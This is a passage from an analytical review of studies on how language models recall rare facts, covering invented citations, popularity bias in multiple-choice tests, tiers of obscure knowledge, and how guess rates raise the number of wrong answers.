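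This is some of the more direct evidence that larger released models recall rarer facts, but the median combines all the topics. A larger model gets more references right on narrow topics, where even the leading paper may have few citations. That alone could lower its median, even if the model recalled no more of the less-cited papers on a broad topic like climate change. Comparing medians within each topic would separate the two effects.

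The median also depends on which papers a model tends to name. In Naser's audit, the larger model in each of two pairs had a slightly lower median, which agrees with the gradient. The medians were 630 citations against 675 for Llama 4, and 1,036 against 1,133 for two small versions of GPT-5. Across all ten models, however, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest medians, about 360 each, and 47% and 57% of their references, respectively, were unconfirmed. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate model, had one of the highest medians. It also listed only about half as many references as most of the others, so it may have named only papers it could recall well.

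The effect of frequency is easier to see within a single model. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references and checked each by hand. Only 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 were invented. Among the real papers, the accuracy of the details rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word.

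GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at much lower citation counts than it did journals and page numbers. Topaz and colleagues also found uneven accuracy across the parts of a reference, in a much larger sample. Among references to real papers with working identifiers, the journal was right in 97% of cases, but the full list of authors in only 52%. Most of the faulty lists began with the correct first author and continued with invented coauthors. A reference therefore contains several facts, and a model can recall some without the others. This is one reason that scores rise gradually with model size. In Smith and colleagues' test, SourceVerify fully verified 30% of references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion, and many of the rest were partly correct at every size.

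### What the smallest models write instead

The weakest models repeated the most common names and works. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's 1971 book *Polyarchy*, with different years attached. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

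These are clear examples of frequency-driven errors. The model has learned what a reference looks like and fills in a common surname as the author. The larger models did this less, at least in the sense that far more of their references were real. But Smith and colleagues didn't count how many of the wrong references at each size had common surnames or famous titles, so the share of errors caused by frequency could have risen or fallen as the models got larger.

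### The estimate of 50 trillion parameters

Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, to score 0.90 on the topic with 32 works. This is far less than the 10¹⁸ parameters in the earlier straight-line extrapolation, but it still extrapolates well beyond the largest model in the fit, and small changes alter the estimate a lot.

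| Basis of the estimate | Parameters needed for 0.90 |
| --- | --- |
| Smith and colleagues' own figure | 50 trillion |
| Published coefficients | 33 trillion |
| Size coefficient one standard error higher | 18 trillion |
| Size coefficient one standard error lower | 66 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured 0.43, with the fitted slope | 76 trillion |
| Refit that counts only whether a title is real | 4 trillion |

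Rounding in the published coefficients could raise the 33 trillion figure only to about 35 trillion, so it doesn't explain the paper's higher figure. The two rows that change the size coefficient hold the others fixed, though in a real fit they would all shift together. But the published standard errors are too small, because they treat all 384 combinations of model and topic as independent. The refit measures something easier than the full quality score, but it uses the same references and accounts for just as much of the variation.

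Perhaps no model could score 0.90 on this topic. OpenAlex's search finds only 32 works on it, and the prompt requires ten. A model that can recall fewer than ten papers on rural dropout might sensibly add real papers on school dropout in general. If Kimi K2 gave all ten papers half marks for relevance, the score could not exceed 0.5, even if every reference were accurate. DeepSeek's 0.43 may partly reflect this. If so, adding parameters would be the wrong remedy.

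### Topic size is not fact frequency

The number of papers on a topic is a poor measure of how often any one of them appears in a model's training text. Suppose that every paper appears equally often and that a model has learned 1% of them at random. That 1% would include about 12,000 papers on climate change and probably none on rural school dropout, so the model could list ten perfect references on the first topic and fail on the second.

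Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines the number of facts with the frequency of each. In their formula, a tenfold increase in parameters offsets a topic being about 1,650 times smaller. In the controlled training runs with invented biographies, a tenfold increase lowered the frequency a fact needed by a factor of only about 14. These results could be consistent if the typical recalled paper in a topic with ten times as many works is mentioned only about 2.3 times as often. The coefficient of 0.46 therefore probably understates how strongly recall depends on the frequency of an individual fact.

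The models also determine which ten papers their lists include, so one that can recall only ten papers on climate change can score as well as one that can recall 10,000. The results are much worse when a researcher chooses the papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?*, gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked four basic questions about each. Most answers were wrong, even for the most cited articles. GPT-4.1 named the right journal for only a small majority of the top-cited ones. Niimi's finding that the journal is among the later details models learn may explain part of the difference, but the freedom to list familiar papers probably explains a good deal of it.

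The prompt gave models little room to decline, and only one of the 912 combinations of model and topic ended in a refusal. Topaz and colleagues, by contrast, found that Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of requests, which gave it the lowest rate of invented references, at 10% of all responses. When it did answer, 21% of its references were invented, compared with 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined.

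The design can't establish that frequency causes better recall either. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training text of any model. All the topics were in English. References may also be better represented in training text than other kinds of facts, so the coefficients may not carry over to birthplaces or film directors.

### References that a model has stored but can't recall

A low score on a narrow topic could mean that the model never stored the papers or that it can't recall them when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer separate questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions (naming the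 club where a band first played, and naming the band that first played at that club).

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% without extra reasoning. The difference between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points for storage and often more than 25 for recall. Calderon and colleagues also found that increasing model size alone led models to store more facts but didn't necessarily improve recall.

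This fits the explanation that a weak signal is lost in noise, since the original passage gives the model many more cues. It fits less well with the idea that trillions of extra parameters are the way to recover rare facts. However, some of the difference comes from the scoring, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Developers also favor Wikipedia as training text, and a paper on a topic with 32 works may be far less familiar to a model than anything in Wikipedia.

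Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. It was less useful for references. In Smith and colleagues' data, the smallest Qwen3 model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.11 with reasoning, but the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.23 to 0.17 and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 0.29 to 0.21. The runs with reasoning also used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the cause of the decline. A reference also gives a model little to reason from, because knowing a paper's topic doesn't reveal who wrote it or where it appeared.

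## Multiple-choice questions with popular wrong answers

When a model writes a reference itself, it is hard to tell whether it couldn't recall the right paper or preferred a more famous one. A multiple-choice question displays the right answer, and the researcher chooses the wrong answers that appear with it. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) used such questions to test whether models prefer famous wrong answers. They concluded that larger models are more accurate but "bias does not diminish". However, their main measure gives a similar result for random guesses. According to the accuracy figures in their appendix, popular wrong answers do not consistently make open models less accurate, and there is no sign that this effect grows with size in the one model family they tested at five sizes.

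### One question with different wrong answers

Their test, PopMCQ, contains 12,210 questions from four existing question sets. EntityQuestions supplies 9,584 of these, and the rest come from Natural Questions, WebQuestions and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. For each question, GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers, some famous and some obscure. A program then ranked the candidates by Wikipedia page views and chose three to appear beside the right answer. The question and the right answer stay the same in these three versions:

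- The baseline (S1) uses three wrong answers chosen at random.
- The "popular trap" (S2) uses the three most popular candidates, all of them more popular than the right answer.
- The reverse control (S5) uses three candidates that are less popular than the right answer.

In one question with a popular wrong answer, the right answer is Marie de' Medici, but the most popular option is Marguerite of Valois. Marie de' Medici scores 0.356 on a scale where the most popular option scores 1. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an open model with 16 billion parameters, chose Marguerite of Valois but assigned her a probability of only 27.6%, slightly above the 25% of a random guess.

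### A correlation that the design produces

Abdallah and colleagues mainly measure bias with a rank correlation between whether a model is right and how popular its chosen option is. The correlation is negative when the model tends to be wrong on the popular options it picks. In the Qwen2.5 family, average accuracy on the trap questions rose from 37.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 57.8% at 32 billion, while the correlation stayed between −0.82 and −0.89. This consistently negative correlation is their main evidence that the bias persists in larger models.

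In the trap, however, the right answer is always the least popular option, so every wrong answer is a more popular one, whatever the reason for choosing it. The table shows four invented questions answered by a program that picks at random.

| Popularity of the wrong options | Popularity of the right option | Popularity of the random pick | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Right |
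| 1.00, 0.95, 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Wrong |
| 1.00, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.85 | Wrong |
| 1.00, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Wrong |

The correlation is −0.77, even though the program has no information about popularity. Kang and Choi's groups of weakly associated facts had a similar problem, because most wrong answers in them would also have had higher counts by chance.

On a long test, the correlation can follow from accuracy alone. If every correct choice is less popular than every wrong choice, and no two choices tie, then

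correlation = −√(3*a*(1 − *a*))

where *a* is the accuracy. This gives −0.75 at an accuracy of 25%, −0.87 at 50% and −0.52 at 90%. On EntityQuestions, the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters answered 62.0% and 65.5% of the trap questions correctly. The formula predicts correlations of −0.84 and −0.82, and the measured values are the same. Ties among popular options strengthen the correlation. This is probably why Falcon-7B, which was hardly better than a guesser on MuSiQue at 26.1%, had a correlation of −0.87 there, compared with −0.85 for the largest Qwen2.5 model.

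The override share is no more useful in the trap, where it is 100% by design. Abdallah and colleagues also report how often models choose one of the more popular options, and how much more popular the chosen option is than the right one. On MuSiQue, both measures are nearly proportional to the error rate. For each of the 22 open models, 93% to 96% of errors count as high-popularity choices, and the average error is 0.71 to 0.75 more popular than the right answer. They report in the abstract that models choose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time, but that figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a random guesser would choose a more popular wrong answer 75% of the time.

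PopDebias, the paper's method for correcting the bias, also benefits from the trap's design. It lowers the probability of popular options, and always picking the least popular option in the trap would score 100% without any knowledge. PopDebias raised Falcon-7B's accuracy in the MuSiQue trap from 26.1% to 77.0%. The bias toward popular names is unlikely to have masked that much knowledge, because Falcon-7B scored only 24.9% in the reverse control without the correction.

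### Accuracy in the trap and the reverse control

A better test is to subtract accuracy in the trap from accuracy in the reverse control. A random guesser scores 25% in both, so its difference is zero. A model misled by popular wrong answers should score higher in the reverse control. The table gives results for MuSiQue.

| Model | Reverse control | Popular trap | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
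| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0% | 33.6% | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2% | 33.3% | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.0% | 47.4% | +1.6 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 52.4% | 52.6% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 55.4% | +9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% | 58.7% | +8.6 |

With 874 questions, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Popular wrong answers did not clearly lower accuracy for most of the open models in the table, but they did for Llama-3.2-3B and the two closed models. Averaged over the 22 open models and all four question sets, accuracy was 42.5% in the baseline, 43.8% in the trap and 43.3% in the reverse control.

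The results differ by question set, though. The open models did 4.6 points worse in the trap than in the reverse control on WebQuestions, but 6.4 points better on EntityQuestions. On the other two sets, the difference was less than half a point.

The reverse control is weaker than described. Many right answers are obscure, and when fewer than three candidates were less popular than the right answer, the researchers used the baseline version instead. They don't report how often this happened. On MuSiQue, the options that models chose in the reverse control were on average slightly more popular than the right answer, so the right answer wasn't always the most popular option. The comparison therefore probably understates any harm from popular wrong answers, but this weakness can't explain why many models did better in the trap.

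Abdallah and colleagues suggest that this is because famous wrong answers can be easier to rule out. A world-famous name may clearly not fit the question, while an obscure one may be the right kind of person or place. Phi-2 is an extreme case, scoring 67.9% on EntityQuestions in the trap, 45.5% in the baseline and 41.9% in the reverse control. A difference near zero could therefore result from two opposite effects cancelling out, a tendency to choose famous names and an advantage in ruling them out.

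They also argue that plausibility can't explain their results, because GPT-4o's plausibility ratings correlated only weakly with popularity (0.19 to 0.23). But that correlation covers all the candidates, while the trap uses only the three most popular. GPT-4o's ratings also may not match which options another model can eliminate.

Another version of the test gives some evidence that models do favor famous names. Each question offers one famous name, two obscure names and "None of the above", which is the right answer. The models chose the famous name 34% of the time and the right answer 11%, which leaves an average of about 27% for each obscure name. They were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to choose the famous name as either obscure one. Some of this modest preference may come from differences in how plausible the names are as answers.

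### The effect of model size

The appendix gives accuracy for every open model, so the same subtraction is possible for all five sizes of Qwen2.5. The figures below are unweighted averages over the four question sets.

| Parameters | Correlation in the trap | Trap accuracy | Reverse-control accuracy | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | −0.89 | 37.4% | 38.5% | +1.1 |
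| 1.5 billion | −0.89 | 43.2% | 45.7% | +2.5 |
| 3 billion | −0.87 | 49.8% | 50.1% | +0.3 |
| 7 billion | −0.87 | 52.4% | 50.5% | −1.9 |
| 32 billion | −0.85 | 57.8% | 56.6% | −1.2 |

The correlation barely changes with model size, but the accuracy difference changes sign. The two smallest models do slightly worse in the trap than in the reverse control, and the two largest do slightly better. Most of this change comes from Natural Questions, where the difference falls with each increase in model size, from +6.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters to −5.8 at 32 billion. On WebQuestions it stays between 5 and 8 points, so popular wrong answers may still mislead the largest model there. On MuSiQue it rises from −3.2 to +1.6, a change small enough to be mostly noise.

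Other model families don't show a steady increase either. The average difference falls from 7.2 to 2.8 points between the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, and from 0.1 to −2.6 between the 2-billion and 9-billion versions of Gemma-2. It rises from 0.1 to 1.0 between the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama-2. Each comparison covers only two sizes.

The decline in Qwen2.5 could occur because larger models are better at ruling out famous options, even if their bias towards those options stays the same. The results therefore can't show that larger models have less popularity bias, but they do show that the nearly constant correlation is poor evidence of constant harm.

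### Why the closed models may differ

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about nine points of accuracy when the wrong options were popular, which is too much to be chance on 874 questions. Phi-4 and the largest Qwen2.5 model lost little or nothing, although they answered about half the questions correctly. Weaker models may lose less because they guess more, and a guess is about as likely to be right whichever wrong options they see, but that doesn't seem to explain the results for these two models.

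Abdallah and colleagues also scored the open and closed models differently. For the open models, they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after "Answer:". For the closed models, they used the letter in the written response. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways the first method can misread a model's answer. The most probable first token may not be one of the letters, because the model would begin with other words and give its answer later. The model may also begin with "A" as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C". Errors like these would push accuracy towards chance in both the trap and the reverse control, and so shrink the difference between them.

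Abdallah and colleagues repeated the baseline and the trap on four open models, scoring answers by the probability of the full sequence instead of only the first token. Accuracy fell by about two points, and all four models still did at least as well in the trap as in the baseline. This makes it less likely that first-token scoring missed a large effect, although they did not test the open models on written responses.

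The closed models' results also contain figures that can't all be right. In the trap, the right answer is the least popular of the four options, so a model's accuracy and its rate of choosing the two most popular options can't add up to more than 100%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they add up to 109% (58.7% and 50.5%), and for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 108%. The mistake may be only in the popularity figures, in which case the nine-point differences would not be affected, but those differences need replication.

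Even if the results are correct, they don't isolate the effect of size, because the closed models differ from the open ones in training as well as size. A nine-point loss could come from a stronger tendency to choose famous names, from knowledge that the format lets the models use more fully, or from the scoring.

### Answers that models can recall without options

Abdallah and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of popular names from a lack of knowledge. They first asked five open models the MuSiQue questions without answer options. They then measured each model's accuracy on the questions it had answered correctly when the options included popular wrong answers. The pooled accuracy was 52.0%, which they interpret as a sharp drop caused by popular names.

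| Model | Correct without options | Trap accuracy on those questions | Trap accuracy on all questions | Reverse-control accuracy on all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.5% | 61.0% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 56.5% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.2% | 33.5% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Phi-4 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 52.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 29.5% | 42.0% | 31.1% | 30.9% |

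Models fail to use much of what they can recall, but this doesn't show that popularity is the cause. Showing that would require the same models' accuracy on the same questions in the baseline and the reverse control, which Abdallah and colleagues don't report. If Llama-3-8B also scored 61% in those two conditions, popular names would have made no difference.

The other columns suggest that the multiple-choice format causes much of the loss. Llama-3-8B recalled 38.5% of the answers without options. If it had chosen those answers correctly and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 54%, but it scored 44.9% in the reverse control. The other four models also scored below their expected results in that control, by 6 to 16 points. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the trap was the same whether or not it could recall the answer, so recall seems to have had little effect on which letter it chose.

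The paper reports that 99.8% of the errors in the same test went to an option more popular than the right answer. This isn't evidence that models prefer popular options, because every wrong option in the trap questions should be more popular than the right answer, which would make the figure 100% for any model.

They also found that, across the 22 open models, 29% of all errors in the trap occurred on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reverse control. Guessing randomly and independently each time would produce 25%, because a wrong first guess leaves a one-in-four chance of being right on the second. On EntityQuestions, models were wrong in the trap and right in the reverse control for 14.2% of the questions, but the average accuracies imply that they were right in the trap and wrong in the reverse control for about 21%.

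*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* gives better evidence about when models use facts they have learned. It checks a model's comparisons of two entities against the model's own numerical estimates. For smaller models, a simple formula based on popularity, the order of the two names and word associations predicted the choices better than the models' own estimates did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their estimates more when the estimates were more reliable, while models with 7 to 8 billion did not. This suggests that larger models depend less on popularity, at least in comparisons of this kind.

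### Reasoning and newer models

Abdallah and colleagues report a weaker bias in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini had a correlation of −0.41 in the trap, compared with −0.61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its advantage in accuracy was much smaller. From the baseline to the trap, accuracy fell 5.6 points for o1-mini, 6.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and differences this small could be chance. The figures for o1-mini also add up to more than 100%.

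Asking ordinary models to reason had little effect. A step-by-step prompt raised accuracy in the trap by 0.4 to 3.8 points for three of four open models and lowered it by 4.3 points for the fourth, Phi-4. But the prompt listed the steps and then ended with "Answer:", the point where the researchers usually read the probabilities of the answer letters. If they did so here, the models had no chance to write out their reasoning. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, prompting for reasoning made models of every size rely more on their numerical knowledge.

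Newer models have replaced all the closed models in this test, so the nine-point losses come from an earlier generation. *Beyond Questions* (2026) includes a more recent model, GPT-5.4, and measures what share of the facts about an entity a model recalls and what share of the model's statements are correct. It divides 600 entities into three groups by popularity, measured by the number of Wikidata statements about each entity. GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts about the least popular group and 39% about the most popular. The share of its statements that were correct changed much less, from 76% to 79%. The difference in correctness was larger for DeepSeek V3.2, which went from 51% for the least popular group to 63% for the most popular.

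## Obscure facts and guessing in the models of 2026

In tests from 2026, larger models recalled more rare facts, but newer models recalled about as many as older ones of the same size. Some of the models that recalled the most facts also gave many more wrong answers than models that recalled fewer, because they guessed more often when they couldn't recall the answer.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

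Li assembled 1,400 questions for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* about facts that a model must have stored because it can't work them out. Many ask for the year a university, museum or bridge opened. Another 345 ask for a named computer scientist's field and one real paper, system, institution or coauthor connected with them.

The questions are sorted into tiers of obscurity by which of six "landmark" models of increasing size answered them correctly. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if the fourth landmark answered it correctly and the third did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that no landmark answered correctly. The last column of the table gives the rise in accuracy for each tenfold increase in parameters, which Li estimated by a fit to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

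| Tier | Smallest landmark that answered correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

The average gain is 15.9 points. Tier 1 gains little because even small models answer most of its questions, and tiers 6 and 7 gain little because most open models are too small to answer them. GPT-5.5 still answered 67% of tier 6, and the strongest models answered 22% to 28% of tier 7, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

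The pattern partly reflects how Li built the tiers. Accuracy on tier 4 had to rise between the 32-billion and 235-billion landmarks because Li selected the tier's questions for that rise. But the tiers also track citation counts, an outside measure of obscurity. The median computer scientist has 6,859 citations in tier 3 and 325 in tier 7.

Li also discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not. Li treats such questions as ambiguous, and many probably are. But this filter would also remove questions on which only the larger model gives a famous wrong answer. So although the test is a good measure of how much models know, it is a poor way to find facts that larger models get wrong more often.

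### Inferring a model's size from its answers

Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among the 93 open models, so Li uses accuracy to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two of the true size. Small differences in score change the estimates a lot. Accuracy rises by 15.9 points with each tenfold increase in size, so an extra five points doubles the estimated size.

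The size estimates are also sensitive to the scoring rules. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that Li's code for the first version of the paper replaced negative tier scores with zero, which raised the scores of small models, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. In the revised paper, Li no longer subtracts points for wrong answers and estimates 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

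Size dominates the overall trend, but models of the same size can score very differently. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, scored like a typical model about four times its size. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, scored like a typical model with 18 billion, perhaps because it often declined to answer. Training and willingness to answer therefore also matter for individual models.

In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters matter more for accuracy than the parameters active for each token. Among 41 such models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41%. The two counts tend to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate, but the result is consistent with Llama 4 Maverick's lead over Scout in recalling references.

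### Newer models of the same size

To test whether better data and training methods had improved rare-fact recall, Li fitted accuracy to size and release date for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points per month of release date, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true change could be zero.

Models of a fixed size improved much faster on reasoning tests, gaining about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. An earlier study of such tests found that the model size needed for a given performance halves about every 3.5 months. If that also applied to obscure facts, Li's accuracy figures would have risen by about 15 points a year instead of 1.6.

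Sturb and LawrenceC found no clear gain in any of the checks they ran on the first version, including comparisons within model families and a fit that left out the open landmark models. Slow progress is still possible, since at the top of Li's interval a year of progress would add 4 points, as much as making a model 1.8 times larger.

This is good evidence that the number of parameters limits how many obscure facts open models learn in practice, but weaker evidence about what they could learn from better data. Developers may have focused their improvements on code and reasoning, which attract more customers than obscure facts do. In earlier experiments, models of the same size learned many more rare facts when their training text restated those facts repeatedly. Newer models may also decline to answer more often, which Li's scoring counts as not knowing the fact.

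### Famous subjects and scattered errors

A famous subject can have obscure facts. Almost every text about a famous bridge gives its name, for example, but few give the year it opened. Li compared questions that ask for a name with questions that ask for a year, and grouped the subjects by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. For subjects covered by one to five editions, the average recognition rate was 30% for names and 26% for years. For subjects covered by at least 16 editions, it was 73% for names but 47% for years.

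Models also seem to have more trouble recognizing people who share the same or similar names. After controlling for citations, Li found that models recognized 23% of computer scientists with common East Asian names and 45% of those with distinctive names. Other factors that vary with the type of name may explain some of this difference.

Li measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to tier 5 and 6 questions that both got wrong. Versions of the same underlying model agreed on 30% to 55% of these questions. Pairs from different developers agreed on 2% on average, with a median of zero. Li didn't record whether a wrong answer was more popular than the right one.

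If most of these errors came from models choosing a wrong answer that is much more common in the training text, as London might be for an obscure person's birthplace, models trained on similar web text should agree more often. The low agreement suggests that wrong answers about very obscure facts are mostly scattered guesses. This conclusion applies less to birthplaces or film directors, because many of Li's questions ask for a year or a researcher's work, where there may be no obvious popular answer for models to share.

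### The advantage of popular entities in ShadowBench

Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, report that models' advantage on popular entities "intensified with model scale". Their multiple-choice questions describe a company, tennis player or actor without giving the name. The model must identify the entity, then choose another true fact about it. The popular entities come from the top 10% and the niche ones from the bottom 10% on a score that combines Wikipedia page views, references and article length.

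The table averages their results over technology, tennis and acting.

| Model | Popular entities | Niche entities | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, without reasoning | 37% | 42% | −5 |
| Llama-3-8B, with reasoning | 49% | 36% | +13 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 46% | 43% | +3 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 92% | 71% | +21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 94% | 74% | +20 |

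The gap in error rates between niche and popular entities is wider in the two strongest models, but those models also make far fewer mistakes about niche entities. With reasoning, the error rate on niche entities is 64% for Llama-3-8B, 50% for Qwen3-8B and 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The small models have a narrow gap mainly because they also make many mistakes about popular entities.

The accuracy gap between popular and niche entities widens because models learn well-documented facts first. This isn't amplification, in which larger models make more frequency-driven errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is already close to 100% on popular entities, so further improvement would mostly narrow the gap. To show amplification, Maharjan and Liu would have needed to find that accuracy on niche entities fell as models grew, or that larger models chose a popular wrong answer more often.

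The evidence that size causes the gap is also weak. The models come from four developers, and two of the models are closed and of unknown size. Llama-3-8B's gap changed by 18 points when the model reasoned before answering, although its size stayed the same. Hiding the name also makes niche entities harder to identify. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 62% on niche actors without the name and 78% with it, a difference that accounts for nearly half of its 37-point gap on actors.

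### Unknown facts times the guess rate

The guess rate is the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The share of all questions that it answers wrongly is therefore

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

A model that knows more can give more wrong answers, as in this invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Small model | Large model |
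| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 300 | 700 |
| Not answered correctly | 700 | 300 |
| Guess rate | 10% | 60% |
| Wrong answers | 70 | 180 |
| Declined | 630 | 120 |

The large model has learned more than twice as many facts as the small one, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers. A user who sees only the wrong answers might conclude that it has learned fewer facts.

The same thing happens in real models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. It reports accuracy, the guess rate (which it calls the hallucination rate) and a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table combines these results with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figures marked "about" are calculated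 from the published ones.

| Model, October 2026 | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

In this table, the more accurate a model is, the more wrong answers it gives. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate, gives about ten times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Argon, the least accurate.

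GPT-6.2 Astra had a guess rate of 59% in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The article ranks the model second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but gives no percentage. If its accuracy were 68%, it would answer about 19% of all questions wrongly. At the same guess rate, it would need an accuracy of about 96% to give as few wrong answers as Gemini 4 Argon.

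These figures don't show that knowledge causes guessing. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only 1 billion parameters, had the lowest guess rate in a September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, at 1%. OpenAI reduced the guess rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy. If both models had GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 63%, wrong answers would have fallen from 34% of all questions to 19%.

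Guess rates also depend on the questions. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used an older set of questions, Argon's guess rate was 15% and its accuracy was 50%. On the new set, its guess rate is 4% and its accuracy is 48%, so results from the two sets aren't comparable.

### Facts that a cautious model leaves out

The formula treats every declined question as a fact the model doesn't know, which isn't always true. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 50% of the questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 63%. Compared with Argon, Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly and less than 3 points more incorrectly. This could be because Carbon knows more or because Argon declined questions it would usually have got right.

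Li found that accuracy fell from 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 51% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. On tier 5, the newer model declined 85% of questions, up from 15% for the older one. It seems unlikely that the newer model had lost so many facts, so most of the fall in accuracy probably comes from declining more often. This affects any measure of accuracy on rare facts, because models have more reason to decline when a fact is obscure.

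Guess rates in Li's test also range from 3% or 4% for the smallest versions of GPT-5 to 98% or 99% for GPT-4.1 and its mini version. Developers' choices about when a model should decline to answer can therefore affect the number of wrong answers more than a large difference in size does. Standard grading pushes those choices towards guessing.

Artificial Analysis breaks down its results by subject and by model size, but not by how rare or popular the facts are. Finding the number of popular wrong answers would take one more factor, the override share:

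popular wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate × override share

Suppose that 80% of Gemini 4 Carbon's wrong answers named something more frequent than the correct answer, but only 40% of Claude Fable 5.1's did. Carbon would appear twice as biased, yet it would make this kind of error on about 4% of all questions, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.1.

### Reasoning and recall without sources

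Reasoning before answering helps models recall some obscure facts, but the benefit is uneven. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning, with no access to outside sources. Accuracy rose in 18 of them, and the average change was +2.3 points. The gains were largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored.

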